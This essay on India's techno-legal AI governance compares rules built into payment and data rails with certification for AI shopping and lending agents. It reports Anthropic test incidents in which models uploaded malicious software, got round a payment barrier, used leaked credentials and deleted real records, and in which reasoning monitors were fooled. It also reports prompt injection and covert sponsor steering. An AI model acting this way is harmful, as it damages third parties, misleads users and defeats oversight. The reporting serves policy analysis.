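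The government's Principal Scientific Adviser released a white paper on AI governance on 23 January 2026, according to IANS's *Centre releases white paper on strengthening AI governance*. In the Independent Directors Databank's summary (2026), the white paper argues that AI systems adapt, spread and cross borders too easily for "command-and-control" laws to work. DT Next's *Flagging governance risks* adds that the authorities mostly enforce existing laws after the harm has happened. The white paper proposes building controls into every stage of an AI system's life and using digital public infrastructure to automate compliance (DSCI, *Summary of Office of PSA's Whitepaper on Strengthening AI Governance*, 2026).

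Volunteers at the software think tank iSPIRT write that India has neither "thousands of judges to adjudicate AI harm" nor "armies of auditors", and iSPIRT considers techno-legal regulation the only feasible way to regulate AI at India's scale. iSPIRT has a stake in the matter. According to its *DEPA is India’s structural response to AI’s prevailing political economy*, iSPIRT conceived the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA), the design behind the Account Aggregator framework, in 2016.

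Scarcity is a good argument for automatic checks on individual payments but a weaker one for dispensing with auditors, because UPI's own rate limits depend on auditors. The government's committee is more modest than iSPIRT. It wants techno-legal measures to "buttress" other policies, and says that DEPA's use in AI training also calls for transparency, bias audits and rules for sensitive sectors.

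For a rule in the infrastructure to work well, five things have to be true:

1. The harmful act passes through the rail.
2. The rail can detect what makes the act harmful.
3. Somebody can write the rule as a condition that software can compute.
4. The operator sets up the check correctly and applies it to powerful participants too.
5. People whom the check wrongly blocks can get redress.

The rule will stop a harmful act only if the first four premises hold. Whether people should accept a rule that works depends a good deal on the fifth.

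### Harm that never reaches the rail

India's rails carry identity checks, payments, orders and personal data, and some AI harms have to pass through them. A fraudster who imitates a relative's voice still needs the victim to send money, so the fraud can be interrupted at the payment rail. But someone who makes a sexual deepfake of a colleague can produce it on a home computer and send it through a messaging app, without a payment, an Aadhaar check or a bank record. The committee discusses watermarking AI-generated content but acknowledges that malicious actors may get round it.

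Training data present a similar problem. Under a proposal called DEPA for AI Training, developers would train models on personal data inside a confidential clean room, a sealed computing environment that hides the underlying records from them. iSPIRT warns that without such enforcement, AI companies will train on data they have no permission to use, because nobody can detect it at scale. However, a company that copies personal data from public websites doesn't need to use the clean room. The committee also points out that this design can do little about a model's effects after training.

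An agent that fails to make a payment may also find a free alternative. In September, Anthropic (2026) described security tests that had gone wrong. In one, its model Mythos 5 tried to upload malicious software to PyPI, the public repository people use to install most Python software. It needed an email address to register, and a phone number to get the email address. It tried to use credentials for online payment processors and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the number. When that failed, it found a free disposable email service that PyPI hadn't blocked, and it uploaded the software.

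A rail can prevent more harm if the government makes it compulsory. For example, the government could require every lender to get borrowers' bank records through an account aggregator. This would make the rail harder to evade, except for agents that pass for their owners. But it would also leave a borrower whom the system wrongly rejects with nowhere else to go.

### What the rail can see

The lawyer Rahul Matthan supports techno-legal regulation and has written a book about it. But in his January 2025 Mint column, *The Report on AI Regulation*, he objected to one use of it in a draft report that preceded the committee's guidelines. The draft suggested giving everyone involved in an AI system a permanent, unique identity and using the consent artefact to record what each did. When the system caused harm, the record would show who was to blame.

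Suppose a lender's AI wrongly rejects the household's application for a refrigerator loan. The fault could lie with the bank that supplied the records, the lender, the company that made the model or the firm that supplied its training data. Under the draft's proposal, an investigator could follow the recorded steps from one party to the next.

Matthan replied that consent managers can't establish permanent, unique identities or see the content that passes through them. Matthan also objected in principle to turning a system designed for privacy into a means of tracking people and companies. The Mint column argued that techno-legal tools don't suit every regulatory problem.

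Matthan is plainly right about what the present system can detect. An account aggregator can't read the bank's records, so it can't check whether they contained the error that led to the rejection. Engineers could change this only by giving up the encryption that protects the customer.

iSPIRT replies that critics conflate separate systems. The consent artefact would control only access to personal data, and a request without a valid artefact would fail. A different system, the proposed AI Chain, would handle liability. It would record every use of an AI model in a distributed ledger, a record of which several organisations hold copies.

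iSPIRT's answer on identity is to use a separate identifier for each service. Aadhaar already does something similar. A person can present a replaceable "Virtual ID" instead of the Aadhaar number, and each agency receives its own token for that person.

Like iSPIRT's signed receipts, the ledger entries would hold only metadata. If a lawful investigation required more, the parties would disclose only the necessary facts. The same technique lets people prove that they are over 18 without revealing their other details.

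This reply addresses the fear of tracking better than it serves the draft's original purpose. Suppose the same customer is number 17 to a shop, 52 to a bank and 90 to a lender. An investigator can't follow the customer's agent from one company to the next unless someone can match the three numbers. Any body that can match them can also track people, whose privacy then depends on who controls that body.

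Treating companies and people differently could avoid part of this conflict. A lender or a model's maker has little claim to anonymity, so it could have a permanent public identifier, while customers could keep a separate identifier for each service. Investigators could then trace most of the responsible parties without building a profile of the household.

The metadata don't resolve Matthan's point about content, though. An investigator might learn from a ledger entry that version 4 of a lender's model rejected an application at 3:12 p.m., and would then know whom to question. But the entry wouldn't show that the model had misread the household's income. The AI Chain could help assign blame once somebody had discovered the harm another way, but it couldn't have stopped the rejection.

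iSPIRT concedes some of this. It accepts that current technology may be unable to limit how AI systems use data in advance, and it hopes to detect violations afterwards, which it calls "challenging but doable". iSPIRT's *DEPA Private Inferencing* is franker about lenders that already have a customer's data. It admits that "there are no technical means to ensure that consent is respected" today.

Its remedy is to let AI models process personal data under privacy guarantees that others can check cryptographically. If the lender received only a credit score, it would have no bank statements to keep too long or use to sell insurance. This design would still need auditors to examine the program that produced the score, because a program can hide other information in its output.

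The committee's final guidelines approach liability differently from the draft that Matthan criticised. Their liability section doesn't mention the consent artefact and recommends that responsibility depend on what each company did, how much risk it could anticipate and how much care it took.

### Rules that software can apply

According to iSPIRT, policies are sets of unambiguous rules, and software can apply them if they are computable. Any exceptions must be written down too. This works well for limits such as the household's Rs 2,000 a week.

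Many legal requirements don't have this form. India's data protection act requires informed consent, for example, and software can't record whether a customer understood a request. A rule that customers must look at the request for at least 30 seconds would be computable, but some people would leave the screen open and read nothing.

Privacy shows how far careful mathematics can go. iSPIRT's plans for training rely on differential privacy, which limits what anyone can learn about one person from the result of a computation. Let *D* and *D*′ be two sets of records that differ only in one person's data. Let *M* be the computation, which adds some random noise to its result. *M* is differentially private with parameter ε if, for every set *S* of possible results,

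Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

With ε = 0.1, including a person's records can make any result at most about 10.5 per cent more likely, so the result reveals very little about that person. Further computations on the same records reveal more, and the values of ε add up, so the operator can limit the total by setting a privacy budget. If the budget is 1, the clean room allows ten computations at ε = 0.1 and refuses the eleventh.

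This turns a vague aim into a rule that software can enforce exactly, but somebody still has to use judgment to choose the budget. With a budget of 1, a person's data could make some result up to 2.7 times as likely, and with a budget of 5, up to 148 times. A smaller budget protects people better but requires more noise, which tends to make the model less accurate. The committee mentions this loss of performance as a trade-off to examine before adopting the design.

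Fairness is harder to check with software. iSPIRT suggests that when a dataset enters the clean room, software could compare the mix of people in it with a baseline set by regulators, and correct any bias it finds. Suppose a lender supplies past loan decisions, half of them about women, and the dataset passes. If the lender's staff used to reject 40 per cent of women and 30 per cent of equally creditworthy men, a model trained on their decisions may learn to do the same. The software would miss this bias because it checks only the mix of people in the dataset.

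iSPIRT does have an answer to the complaint that nobody can list in advance all the ways AI will fail. Where people know the possible failures, it would rely 80 per cent on law and 20 per cent on technology. Where they don't, it would reverse the proportions, start with a basic technical system and revise it as failures come to light. Legislation, it argues, would change too slowly.

UPI's history gives this some support. NPCI's new limits on status checks took effect less than four months after the April 2025 outage, and few legislatures work that fast. But NPCI wrote those limits only after the failure. A specific rule can block only what its author thought to describe, so it seems odd to rely most heavily on such rules where the failures are least known. Broad limits suit those cases better. For example, a value cap reduces the possible loss from an agent's mistakes, even unforeseen ones,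 provided the loss takes the form of payments.

### A barrier that wasn't there

Anthropic describes four incidents, covering seven test runs, in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models' task was to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. In all four incidents, the instructions stated that there was no internet access, but the environment, built by an outside company, had a configuration mistake that left the connection open. That mistake allowed Mythos 5 to reach PyPI.

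Fifteen systems installed the malicious package from Mythos 5, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 confused its fictional target with a real company with a similar name, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

Anthropic believes none of this would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. The incidents are therefore good evidence for the value of barriers, since the models' own restraint failed. They also show how long people can overlook a missing barrier. One incident took place in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August. Its first search had covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that included this incident. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity.

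The people running these tests presumably believed what they told the models. They could probably have found the mistake by trying to open an outside website from inside the test environment. A bank can check a spending cap in the same way, by submitting a payment of Rs 2,001 under a mandate for Rs 2,000 and seeing whether it fails. The bank learns much more from a few such tests than it would from a few tests of an agent, because every later payment of Rs 2,001 will get the same result until somebody changes the software.

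But the more organisations apply a check, the more likely it is that at least one gets it wrong. Suppose 500 banks each have a 1 per cent chance of setting up the cap incorrectly. On average five will do so, and if their mistakes are independent, the chance that all 500 get it right is about 0.7 per cent (0.99⁵⁰⁰). An attacker could look for the banks with the mistake. If NPCI applied the cap itself, there would be one configuration to test, although an error in it would affect every household at once. This is another reason for NPCI to back up the banks' own checks, since a payment over the cap would then go through only if both the bank's check and NPCI's failed.

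Anthropic also examined whether monitoring software would have caught the incidents. New monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because they accepted the model's repeated claims that its surroundings were simulated. Monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour. A value cap avoids this problem because it limits the amount paid whatever the agent's reasons for paying. Even so, Anthropic regards secure infrastructure as only one of several necessary layers.

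### A rule for the largest apps

An operator can have a precise rule and the technical means to enforce it, and still not enforce it. In November 2020 NPCI announced that no outside app could start more than 30 per cent of UPI payments, measured over the previous three months. It wanted to give newer apps room to grow and spread payments more evenly.

NPCI's nine-page *Standard Operating Procedure (SOP)* (2021) sets out how to compute an app's share of UPI payments. The successful payments made from the app are divided by all successful UPI payments. The rest of the document deals with awkward cases. A payment requested by a shop counts towards the customer's app, not the shop's. Cashback that an app pays its users counts in the total but not towards the app's own share. A customer who re-registers the same app on a new phone isn't counted as a new customer.

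The procedure sets out what should happen as an app grows. At 25 per cent, NPCI sends an alert. Above 27 per cent, the app and its bank have to show what they are doing to comply. Above 30 per cent, the app must stop signing up new customers, but existing customers can keep making payments. NPCI may grant, and later extend, an exemption of up to six months. If the app still doesn't comply, NPCI can impose penalties or block new sign-ups from its central system.

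Apps already above the cap had until the end of 2022 to comply. NPCI extended the deadline to the end of 2024, and then to 31 December 2026. On 30 November, Business Standard's *MDR delay clouds decision on Dec 31 deadline for UPI market share* (2026) reported that a third, probably shorter, extension was likely, but that NPCI hadn't decided. In October, PhonePe's share was 45.1 per cent and Google Pay's was 31.9 per cent.

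There are respectable reasons for waiting. Smaller apps need money to attract customers. Many in the industry hoped a merchant discount rate, a fee shops pay on each transaction, would provide it, but the fee hasn't returned to UPI. PhonePe's co-founder Rahul Chari also argues that the risk of depending on a few apps is "a solved engineering problem", because customers can easily switch. The two leading apps' combined share has fallen anyway, from 85.1 per cent in October 2024 to 77 per cent in October 2026.

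Enforcement would also be slow. If the number of PhonePe payments stayed constant, UPI would have to grow by about 50 per cent before PhonePe's share fell to 30 per cent. At 2025's growth rate, that would take about 17 months, and longer in practice because PhonePe's existing customers would keep making more payments. Google Pay would need less than three months on the same assumption. NPCI therefore has a reason to start early, because more people will depend on the largest apps if it waits.

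NPCI would face the same difficulty if two companies came to supply most of India's shopping agents. It could easily suspend a faulty agent that had 100 users. But if 100 million households relied on the agent, suspending it on the eve of a festival would cause an outcry, and NPCI would have a strong reason to give the maker more time.

The comparison isn't exact, because a concentrated market does no visible damage on an ordinary day, while an agent that spends people's money by mistake soon does. NPCI acted quickly against one bank after the outage of April 2025, but that measure was narrow and temporary, so it is weak evidence of how NPCI would treat a company on which nearly half of UPI's payments depend.

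When NPCI announced the extension in 2024, it explained that it had considered "various factors", according to Finextra's *India delays UPI market share cap deadline*. A rule would be harder to postpone quietly if the payment system enforced it by default. NPCI's central system could block new sign-ups once an app passed the limit, unless NPCI published an exemption that named the app, gave reasons and had an expiry date. NPCI could still be lenient, but others could judge its reasons.

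### Fingerprints and food rations in Jharkhand

Some of the best evidence about wrongful refusals comes from food rations in the Indian state of Jharkhand, where shops supply heavily subsidised grain to poor households. To prevent theft, the state began to require a household member to confirm their identity with a fingerprint, which a device in the shop checked against Aadhaar.

Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, studied the change in an experiment covering areas with about 15 million beneficiaries. The state introduced the check earlier in some randomly chosen areas than in others, which let them compare the two groups. They measured leakage (grain the government released but households never received) and whether legitimate households got less.

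The fingerprint check by itself didn't measurably reduce leakage, probably because a fingerprint shows who came to the shop but not how much grain the shopkeeper handed over. A shopkeeper could still record ten kilograms and supply nine. Among households that hadn't linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card beforehand, the check reduced the value of the benefits they received by about 10 per cent.

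Leakage did fall in 2017, after the state started using the electronic records to calculate how much grain each shop should still have in stock and sent the shop correspondingly less. Roughly a fifth to a third of this reduction came out of what households received, and the rest came out of leakage. During the reforms, 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to their benefits at some point.

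In Ideas for India's *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, the economist Jean Drèze and co-authors object that summaries of the study made it seem that there was experimental evidence that fingerprint checks had reduced leakage. They seem to be right about the experiment. Leakage fell only after the state changed how it supplied the shops, everywhere at once, so the evidence for the fall rests mainly on a comparison over time. That evidence is still useful, but other events in the same months could also have affected leakage.

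Muralidharan and colleagues attribute the harm mainly to how the state managed the transition, which suggests that much of it was avoidable. The state could have given households longer to link their Aadhaar numbers or, before cutting supplies, written off old stock that existed only on paper. But a family that goes without grain suffers much the same harm whether the fingerprint reader or the timetable was at fault.

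A household whose grocery agent is blocked is much better off, because somebody can enter the PIN and buy the rice. Designers of limits for agents should preserve this option. It would disappear if shops accepted orders only from agents, or if the error that blocked the agent also froze the bank account. People who use an agent because they can't see the screen or can't read may not have it even now.

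### Getting a mistake corrected

Automatic checks also create work for people. Suppose a new check wrongly refuses one UPI payment in a thousand. At 824 million payments a day, that is 824,000 wrongful refusals. If every one led to a complaint that took ten minutes to resolve, the work would occupy about 17,000 people for eight hours a day. Most customers would try again or pay in cash, so there would be fewer complaints than this. But if India lacks judges and auditors, as iSPIRT argues, it may struggle to handle complaints about the checks as well as complaints about AI.

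An exact numerical rule, such as a spending cap, makes few errors of this kind as long as it has the right numbers. Checks that guess whether a payment looks suspicious make many more. It therefore makes sense to let exact rules refuse payments outright and to have checks that guess ask the household for confirmation first.

The government's committee recommends requiring organisations that deploy AI to provide ways to complain that are easy to find, work in several languages and lead to an answer within a reasonable time. This would help a customer with a complaint against the maker of a grocery agent. But it might not cover NPCI, which could refuse the agent's payment under a simple rule without using any AI. Customers can take complaints about their bank to the Reserve Bank's ombudsman, but the bank may reply that it was only following NPCI's rule.

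Rajkotwala and Jadhav complain that no Indian statute defines digital public infrastructure or its safeguards, and this complaint is most serious here. They distinguish systems that rest on a statute, such as Aadhaar, from those that non-profit companies run with the state's backing, such as UPI. The companies fall outside the Right to Information Act, which lets citizens demand documents from public authorities. If NPCI suspended an agent or exempted a large app from a limit, a customer would have no right under that act to see why.

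Ownership adds to the problem. In 2016 a committee for the Ministry of Finance found that ten large banks held about three-quarters of NPCI's shares. It recommended spreading ownership more widely and separating the running of the infrastructure from its regulation. NPCI had no obligation to follow these recommendations, and it still promotes its own payment app, BHIM. BHIM might well gain customers if NPCI enforced the market-share cap, so self-interest doesn't explain the delays. But if NPCI blocked PhonePe's new sign-ups, PhonePe could reasonably question whether NPCI was enforcing a rule or helping BHIM.

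The public also needs a way to check whether a system works as its operator claims. Digi Yatra, run by a non-profit company, lets passengers go through Indian airports using face recognition. The government said that passengers' data was stored on their own phones and shared only with the airports. In 2024, technical reporting alleged that the original app also sent data to cloud servers associated with the private company that had built it. By then, millions of travellers had used the system. No law had required an independent assessment before launch.

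A statute would give people something to enforce in court. Aadhaar has one, and in 2018 the Supreme Court examined its rules on stored records and struck some down. NPCI makes its rules by circular. A court might review them because NPCI performs a public function, but a household whose agent NPCI had suspended would probably have to win that argument before a judge considered the suspension.

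## Seven failures, and which approach stops them

A rule that customers can't easily challenge in court may still be worth having if it prevents enough harm. How much harm a rule or a certificate prevents depends on what goes wrong. The two approaches differ greatly in how well they prevent seven possible failures, most of which involve the household's grocery agent.

This comparison assumes that both approaches work well. NPCI recognises the agent, enforces the household's cap of Rs 2,000 a week and limits requests at its own servers. A competent, honest assessor has tested the agent, and nobody deploys an agent that fails the test. Both assumptions are optimistic, since NPCI's protocol for agents hasn't launched and makers usually choose their own assessors.

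### A loop that floods the rail

Suppose a bug makes the agent ask UPI for the status of one payment 100 times a second. NPCI's servers refuse every request after the third, so the agent can't flood UPI with status requests as banks' software did in April 2025. If the bug makes the agent repeat purchases instead, the weekly cap limits the loss.

An assessor could easily find this bug by withholding the confirmation of a test payment and counting the requests that follow. NPCI's rules specify the correct number, so nobody has to judge how well the agent did. But the bug might appear only in a situation the assessor didn't think to create, such as a confirmation that arrives twice.

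The remaining danger is that many copies of the agent could have the bug at once. If 100,000 did, they would send 10 million requests a second, about 1,000 times the rate at which UPI handles payments. Even refusing a request takes some capacity, so NPCI would have to block the product before its requests reached the payment servers, or get the maker to switch it off.

### Text planted on a web page

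Anyone who can put text where an agent will read it can try to change what the agent does. The attack in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) makes the agent serve the attacker's purposes through help it was already allowed to give, without changing any facts about the products. A check of the agent's mandate would therefore find nothing wrong.

The cap still limits the loss. The household could also restrict the mandate to shops it already uses. That would block a payment to a stranger, but not a payment to one of those shops if the shop had planted the text. A payment rail cannot detect an agent that gives away the household's address instead of its money.

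Assessors can plant their own text and fail the agents that follow it. But an experiment with false news suggests that tests using well-known attacks can mislead. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) gave three AI models a holding of 300 shares and replayed hoaxes that had moved real markets. One was a 2013 tweet, sent from the Associated Press's hacked account, that reported explosions at the White House.

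When the tweet named Barack Obama, as the original did, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash sold shares in 28 per cent of its decisions. When it didn't sell, it usually mentioned the hack or called the report a hoax. When the tweet said "the President", the model sold in 96 per cent. With Obama named, it had apparently recalled the incident rather than assessed the report. An agent may also recall other published attacks, so an assessor who tested it only on those could overrate it.

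### An agent that favours a paying seller

Suppose a grocery chain pays the agent's maker a commission, and the agent shops there even though prices are 5 per cent higher. A household that spends its whole allowance loses about Rs 5,000 a year. Together, 100,000 such households would lose about Rs 500 million a year, more than twice what an attacker could take in a week by hijacking every copy of the agent.

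UPI would approve all of these payments. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test for agents that bargain on a person's behalf, takes several duties from agency law. Its duty of obedience requires the agent to stay within its authority, and its duty of loyalty forbids any deal worse than the customer's limit. The grocery agent meets both. Only a separate measure of how good a deal the customer got would reveal the problem.

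Many models favour sponsors when a company asks them to. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, had 23 models act as a travel company's booking assistant. The company's instructions encouraged but did not require the models to recommend sponsoring airlines, whose flights cost about twice as much as the alternative. Eighteen models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast and 28 per cent for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, the models recommended it to 64 per cent of customers who seemed well off and 49 per cent of those who didn't.

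People are bad at noticing this. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. Of those using an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top, 22.4 per cent chose one, compared with 61.2 per cent of those using a chatbot instructed to promote them. Adding a warning and "Sponsored" labels lowered the chatbot figure to 55.5 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the chatbot was instructed to hide its aim, 40.7 per cent chose a sponsored book and only about 15 per cent of participants reported any bias. A household that lets its agent do the shopping sees even less than these readers did.

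An assessor can't simply count how often the agent picks the paying seller, because agents have other odd preferences. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop that showed eight products in two rows, and randomly varied their positions, prices, ratings and labels. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made Claude Sonnet 4 about five times as likely to choose it. All three models tested were slightly less likely to choose a product with a "Sponsored" label. So an agent may favour a seller just because of the page layout, and it may resist a shop's advertising while following its own maker's instructions.

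The assessor therefore needs to change the commission and keep everything else the same. Liu (2026), in *TourMart*, proposes such an audit for travel agents. A simulated traveller considers the same trip twice, once with a message from an AI that knows about the commission and once with a plain description. In 143 pairs, the AI's message raised acceptances by 7.7 percentage points, a net change of 11 decisions. The effect was smaller for a second simulated traveller that used a different model. Liu chose trips that the travellers were close to accepting or rejecting, so the effect on ordinary customers would probably be smaller. But the method would work on a grocery agent, and an assessor with full access could also read the maker's instructions and its contracts with shops.

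An assessor who compares only the agents' choices may miss some of the steering. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) points out that a shopping agent can also steer through the questions it asks. Asking whether the family would like premium rice already narrows the choice, so the assessor should compare the conversations as well.

The household could also use a simple remedy that needs neither approach. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the flight test with ten open models and two from OpenAI. When the customer first asked for a neutral comparison table, the open models' rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9 to 1.0 per cent. The household could make this request a standing instruction. That might not work if the maker had trained its agent to favour the chain, since the tested models had only received a suggestion.

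### Many agents acting at the same moment

Agents built on the same model may respond to the same news in the same way. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested this with 50 copies of one GPT model that each chose between two roads every day. A trip takes 20 + 80*n*/*N* minutes when *n* of the *N* drivers take that road, so everyone needs 60 minutes if the drivers split evenly.

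When a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, the agents' trips averaged 64 minutes. Ezaki and colleagues then added a sentence warning that many drivers would see the message and switch. About 96 per cent of the agents then avoided the named road and crowded onto the other, and the average rose to 95 minutes. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, an agent on the crowded road could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone, but few did, and the pattern lasted for 100 rounds. Groups of people who received the same warning stayed close to an even split. Two other model families also shifted towards avoiding the named road, but did not get stuck on one road.

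NPCI could cause this sort of crowding by accident. Suppose it told every shopping agent that UPI was quieter after 9:30 p.m. but that other agents might also delay their payments until then. Depending on the model, nearly all the agents might still pay during the evening peak, or nearly all might wait until after 9:30.

A rail can also make agents behave differently from each other. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents shared capacity for eight jobs. Giving each agent a different number raised the average count of completed jobs from 6.0 to 7.25 with one model and from 5.0 to 7.25 with another. Giving all nine the same number made the first model do worse than giving them none. A third model, Haiku, made the same choice in every condition. NPCI could go further and assign each agent a time slot, which wouldn't depend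 on how the agent interpreted its number.

Agents can also fail together by doing too little. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams in which each user had a separate agent with a single agent that served all the users. It covered 77 scenarios in four settings, with up to five models. In one setting, researchers' agents shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result, compared with 64 per cent for the single agent. As teams of Claude Sonnet 5 grew from four agents to sixteen, the share that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. A cap on requests does not help with this failure, because the agents are already sending too few.

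A different rule did help in another setting, where several people's agents shared a food order or a booking. One user had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the teams honoured it about half as often as the single agent did. Often the agent that completed the order hadn't yet received the message about the request. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed cases with a check in the ordering system that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. The teams then honoured the request in 73 per cent of Opus 5 runs and 62 per cent of Sonnet 5 runs, compared with 46 and 30 per cent in reruns without the check.

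The losses could be much larger in financial markets. Wang and Saxena simulated a market for one thinly traded share, with hundreds of traders that made decisions the way the tested models had. Each trader held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes. A false report of an investigation, which on its own lowered the price by 0.1 per cent, caused a fall of at least 5 per cent in every run with 400 traders. The trading pause that American exchanges use for shares in large companies didn't start in any of 300 runs. A faster automatic halt and fixed loss limits, both outside the AI model, prevented the crashes.

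An assessor who examined one of these traders would have learned that it sold on bad news, as many sensible investors do. Even a test with many copies could have missed the danger, because with DeepSeek's model, 100 agents caused a crash in 2 per cent of runs and 200 agents caused one in 92 per cent. Nobody knows before certification how many customers a product will have, but an exchange or a payment operator can see the number as it grows.

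It isn't clear how likely such crashes are in practice. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) describes another simulated market, where prices followed the asset's true value more closely as AI traders replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The results may differ because these agents reacted to a real gap between price and value, while Wang and Saxena's reacted to a lie. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) cites Federal Reserve experiments in which AI agents followed the crowd less than people did. None of the studies it reviews recorded coordination between different firms' agents in a live market.

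### Data reused for another purpose

The lender that received the household's bank records for the refrigerator loan could later use them to sell insurance, and the account aggregator can't prevent that.

An assessor with access to the lender's computers could look for the file in the insurance department's database. Without that access, a volunteer could apply for a loan with a phone number used nowhere else and wait for an insurance salesman to call. Companies that rent out mailing lists have long used a similar method, planting false addresses to catch customers who reuse a list without paying. Both checks would detect the reuse only after it had happened, and the phone test could miss a lender that used the records only to set prices.

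Chan and colleagues suggest that certificates for agents could cover what data an agent collects. This would help with the grocery agent, which learns a good deal about the household without any consent artefact. But such a certificate wouldn't cover everything others can infer from the agent's behaviour. In *When Agents Shop for You* (2026), a buyer's agent discusses headphones with a seller's agent for up to four turns. The conversation can reveal how much the buyer would pay, even though the buyer's agent never states it. A seller who raised the price accordingly would be using information that nobody had consented to share, and the payment would still fall within the cap.

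### A lending agent that treats groups unequally

The infrastructure is least useful here, because neither the account aggregator nor the payment rail learns which applications the lender refused.

An assessor can submit matched applications, but has to compare the reasons for refusal as well as the approval rates. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) describes an audit of four small open models with real American mortgage applications. The auditors varied whether the home was in a mainly white or a minority neighbourhood and used four sets of instructions, running 267,936 evaluations in all. They found racial disparities in the reasons the models gave for refusals. A lender could pass a test of approval rates while more applicants from minority areas received the reason "Other", which gives them nothing to correct or dispute.

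Telling the models to avoid bias didn't reliably help. It sometimes increased the disparities and widened the gap in the use of "Other" across the models. In an earlier audit, in 2024, Donald Bowen and three co-authors found that Black applicants would have needed credit scores about 120 points higher than white applicants to be approved as often by the AI models they tested. In that audit, a simple instruction to be unbiased removed the gap in approvals. The two results suggest that the effect of such an instruction depends on the model, so an assessor should repeat the whole test after a lender adds one.

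The assessor also has to know which groups to compare. An assessor using an American test of race would learn little about bias by caste or religion in India, where a surname can indicate either. The problem extends beyond loans. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, 2026) lists 506 everyday decisions in which models showed significant bias when they took on personas of different races, genders or political views. No assessor could test every combination of group and decision. Even when a finding about averages is sound, a rejected applicant can't tell from it whether the lender would have approved someone else with the same finances.

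### An update that changes the agent overnight

The grocery agent switches overnight from the family's usual brands to others after an update to its underlying model, but its certificate still describes the version before the update.

Allouah and colleagues saw something like this while they were still writing their paper, when Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. Offered the same products, the new version most often chose a different office lamp and a different toilet paper. One Fitbit watch's share fell by about 25 percentage points. The preview had chosen slightly more often from the bottom row of the page, while the release chose more often from the top.

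A model can also apparently change while keeping the same name. Allouah and colleagues repeated their main experiment in late September 2025, less than two months after the first run. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 behaved much as before. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, being in the top row multiplied a product's odds of selection by about 1.4 in August and about 1.9 in September. Maier and colleagues found that GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight in 45 per cent of trials, while the original results implied about 71 per cent. They think the simplest explanation is that OpenAI changed the model in between.

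The cap still applies to the new version, so the household can't suddenly lose a month's money. UPI's records might also reveal the change before the next assessment. If 100,000 households' agents switched from one shop to another on the same night, NPCI could ask the maker why, though the reason might be a better price. But if the agents switched between brands at the same supermarket, the payments would look the same as before.

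### The cases side by side

In the table, "stops" means the approach would normally prevent the harm, and "limits the damage" means it would make the harm smaller or rarer.

| Failure | Rules in the rail | Certificate | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A loop floods the rail | Stops | Limits the damage | Overload if every copy fails at once |
| Planted text redirects the agent | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Losses below the cap, and leaked information |
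| The agent favours a paying seller | Misses | Stops | Steering too slight for the tests to measure |
| Many agents act at once | Limits the damage | Misses | Crowding, and losses before a halt |
| A lender reuses data | Misses | Detects later | Use of the data before anyone notices |
| A lending agent treats groups unequally | Misses | Limits the damage | Small gaps, and groups nobody tested |
| An update changes the agent | Limits the damage | Detects later | Worse choices within the cap until the next test |

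Rules built into shared infrastructure work best when the harm can be measured as a quantity, such as too many requests or too much money. They miss the harm when it comes from the agent's choice among permitted actions, or from what somebody did afterwards. Chan and colleagues compare work on the agent itself to driver training, and infrastructure to traffic lights and speed limits. By that analogy, certification is the driving test. A speed camera works regardless of the driver's skill, but it can't detect whether a taxi driver took a longer route to raise the fare.

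Planted text doesn't fit this division well, because the attacker can adapt to both approaches by taking less than the cap and using wording that no assessor has tried. The rail's own messages can cause crowding, even though crowding looks like a problem of quantity, which a rail should handle well. The reuse of data fits least well. It breaches the recorded permission that consent managers exist to enforce, but they can't see it happen, and an assessor may arrive only after the lender has sold the insurance.

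## Making access to a rail depend on certification

A value cap can't stop the grocery agent from favouring a chain that pays its maker, and a certificate that could reveal the problem has no effect if nobody reads it. A rail operator can deal with both weaknesses by admitting only certified agents, or by giving uncertified ones tighter limits. The maker then needs the certificate to do business, even if no household asks to see it.

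Certification also lets the operator learn things it can't observe itself. When NPCI receives a signed payment request, the signature looks the same whether the agent's maker guards the signing key or lets a contractor copy it. An assessor can visit the maker and find out. NPCI could then let agents spend up to Rs 2,000 a week if their makers guard their keys, and up to Rs 500 if they don't.

NPCI already makes banks arrange security audits of payment apps, but its protocol for agents hasn't launched, so nobody has tried making shopping agents' access to UPI depend on certification. The closest examples are stock trading in India, instant payments in Brazil and data sharing in Australia.

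### Trading algorithms in India

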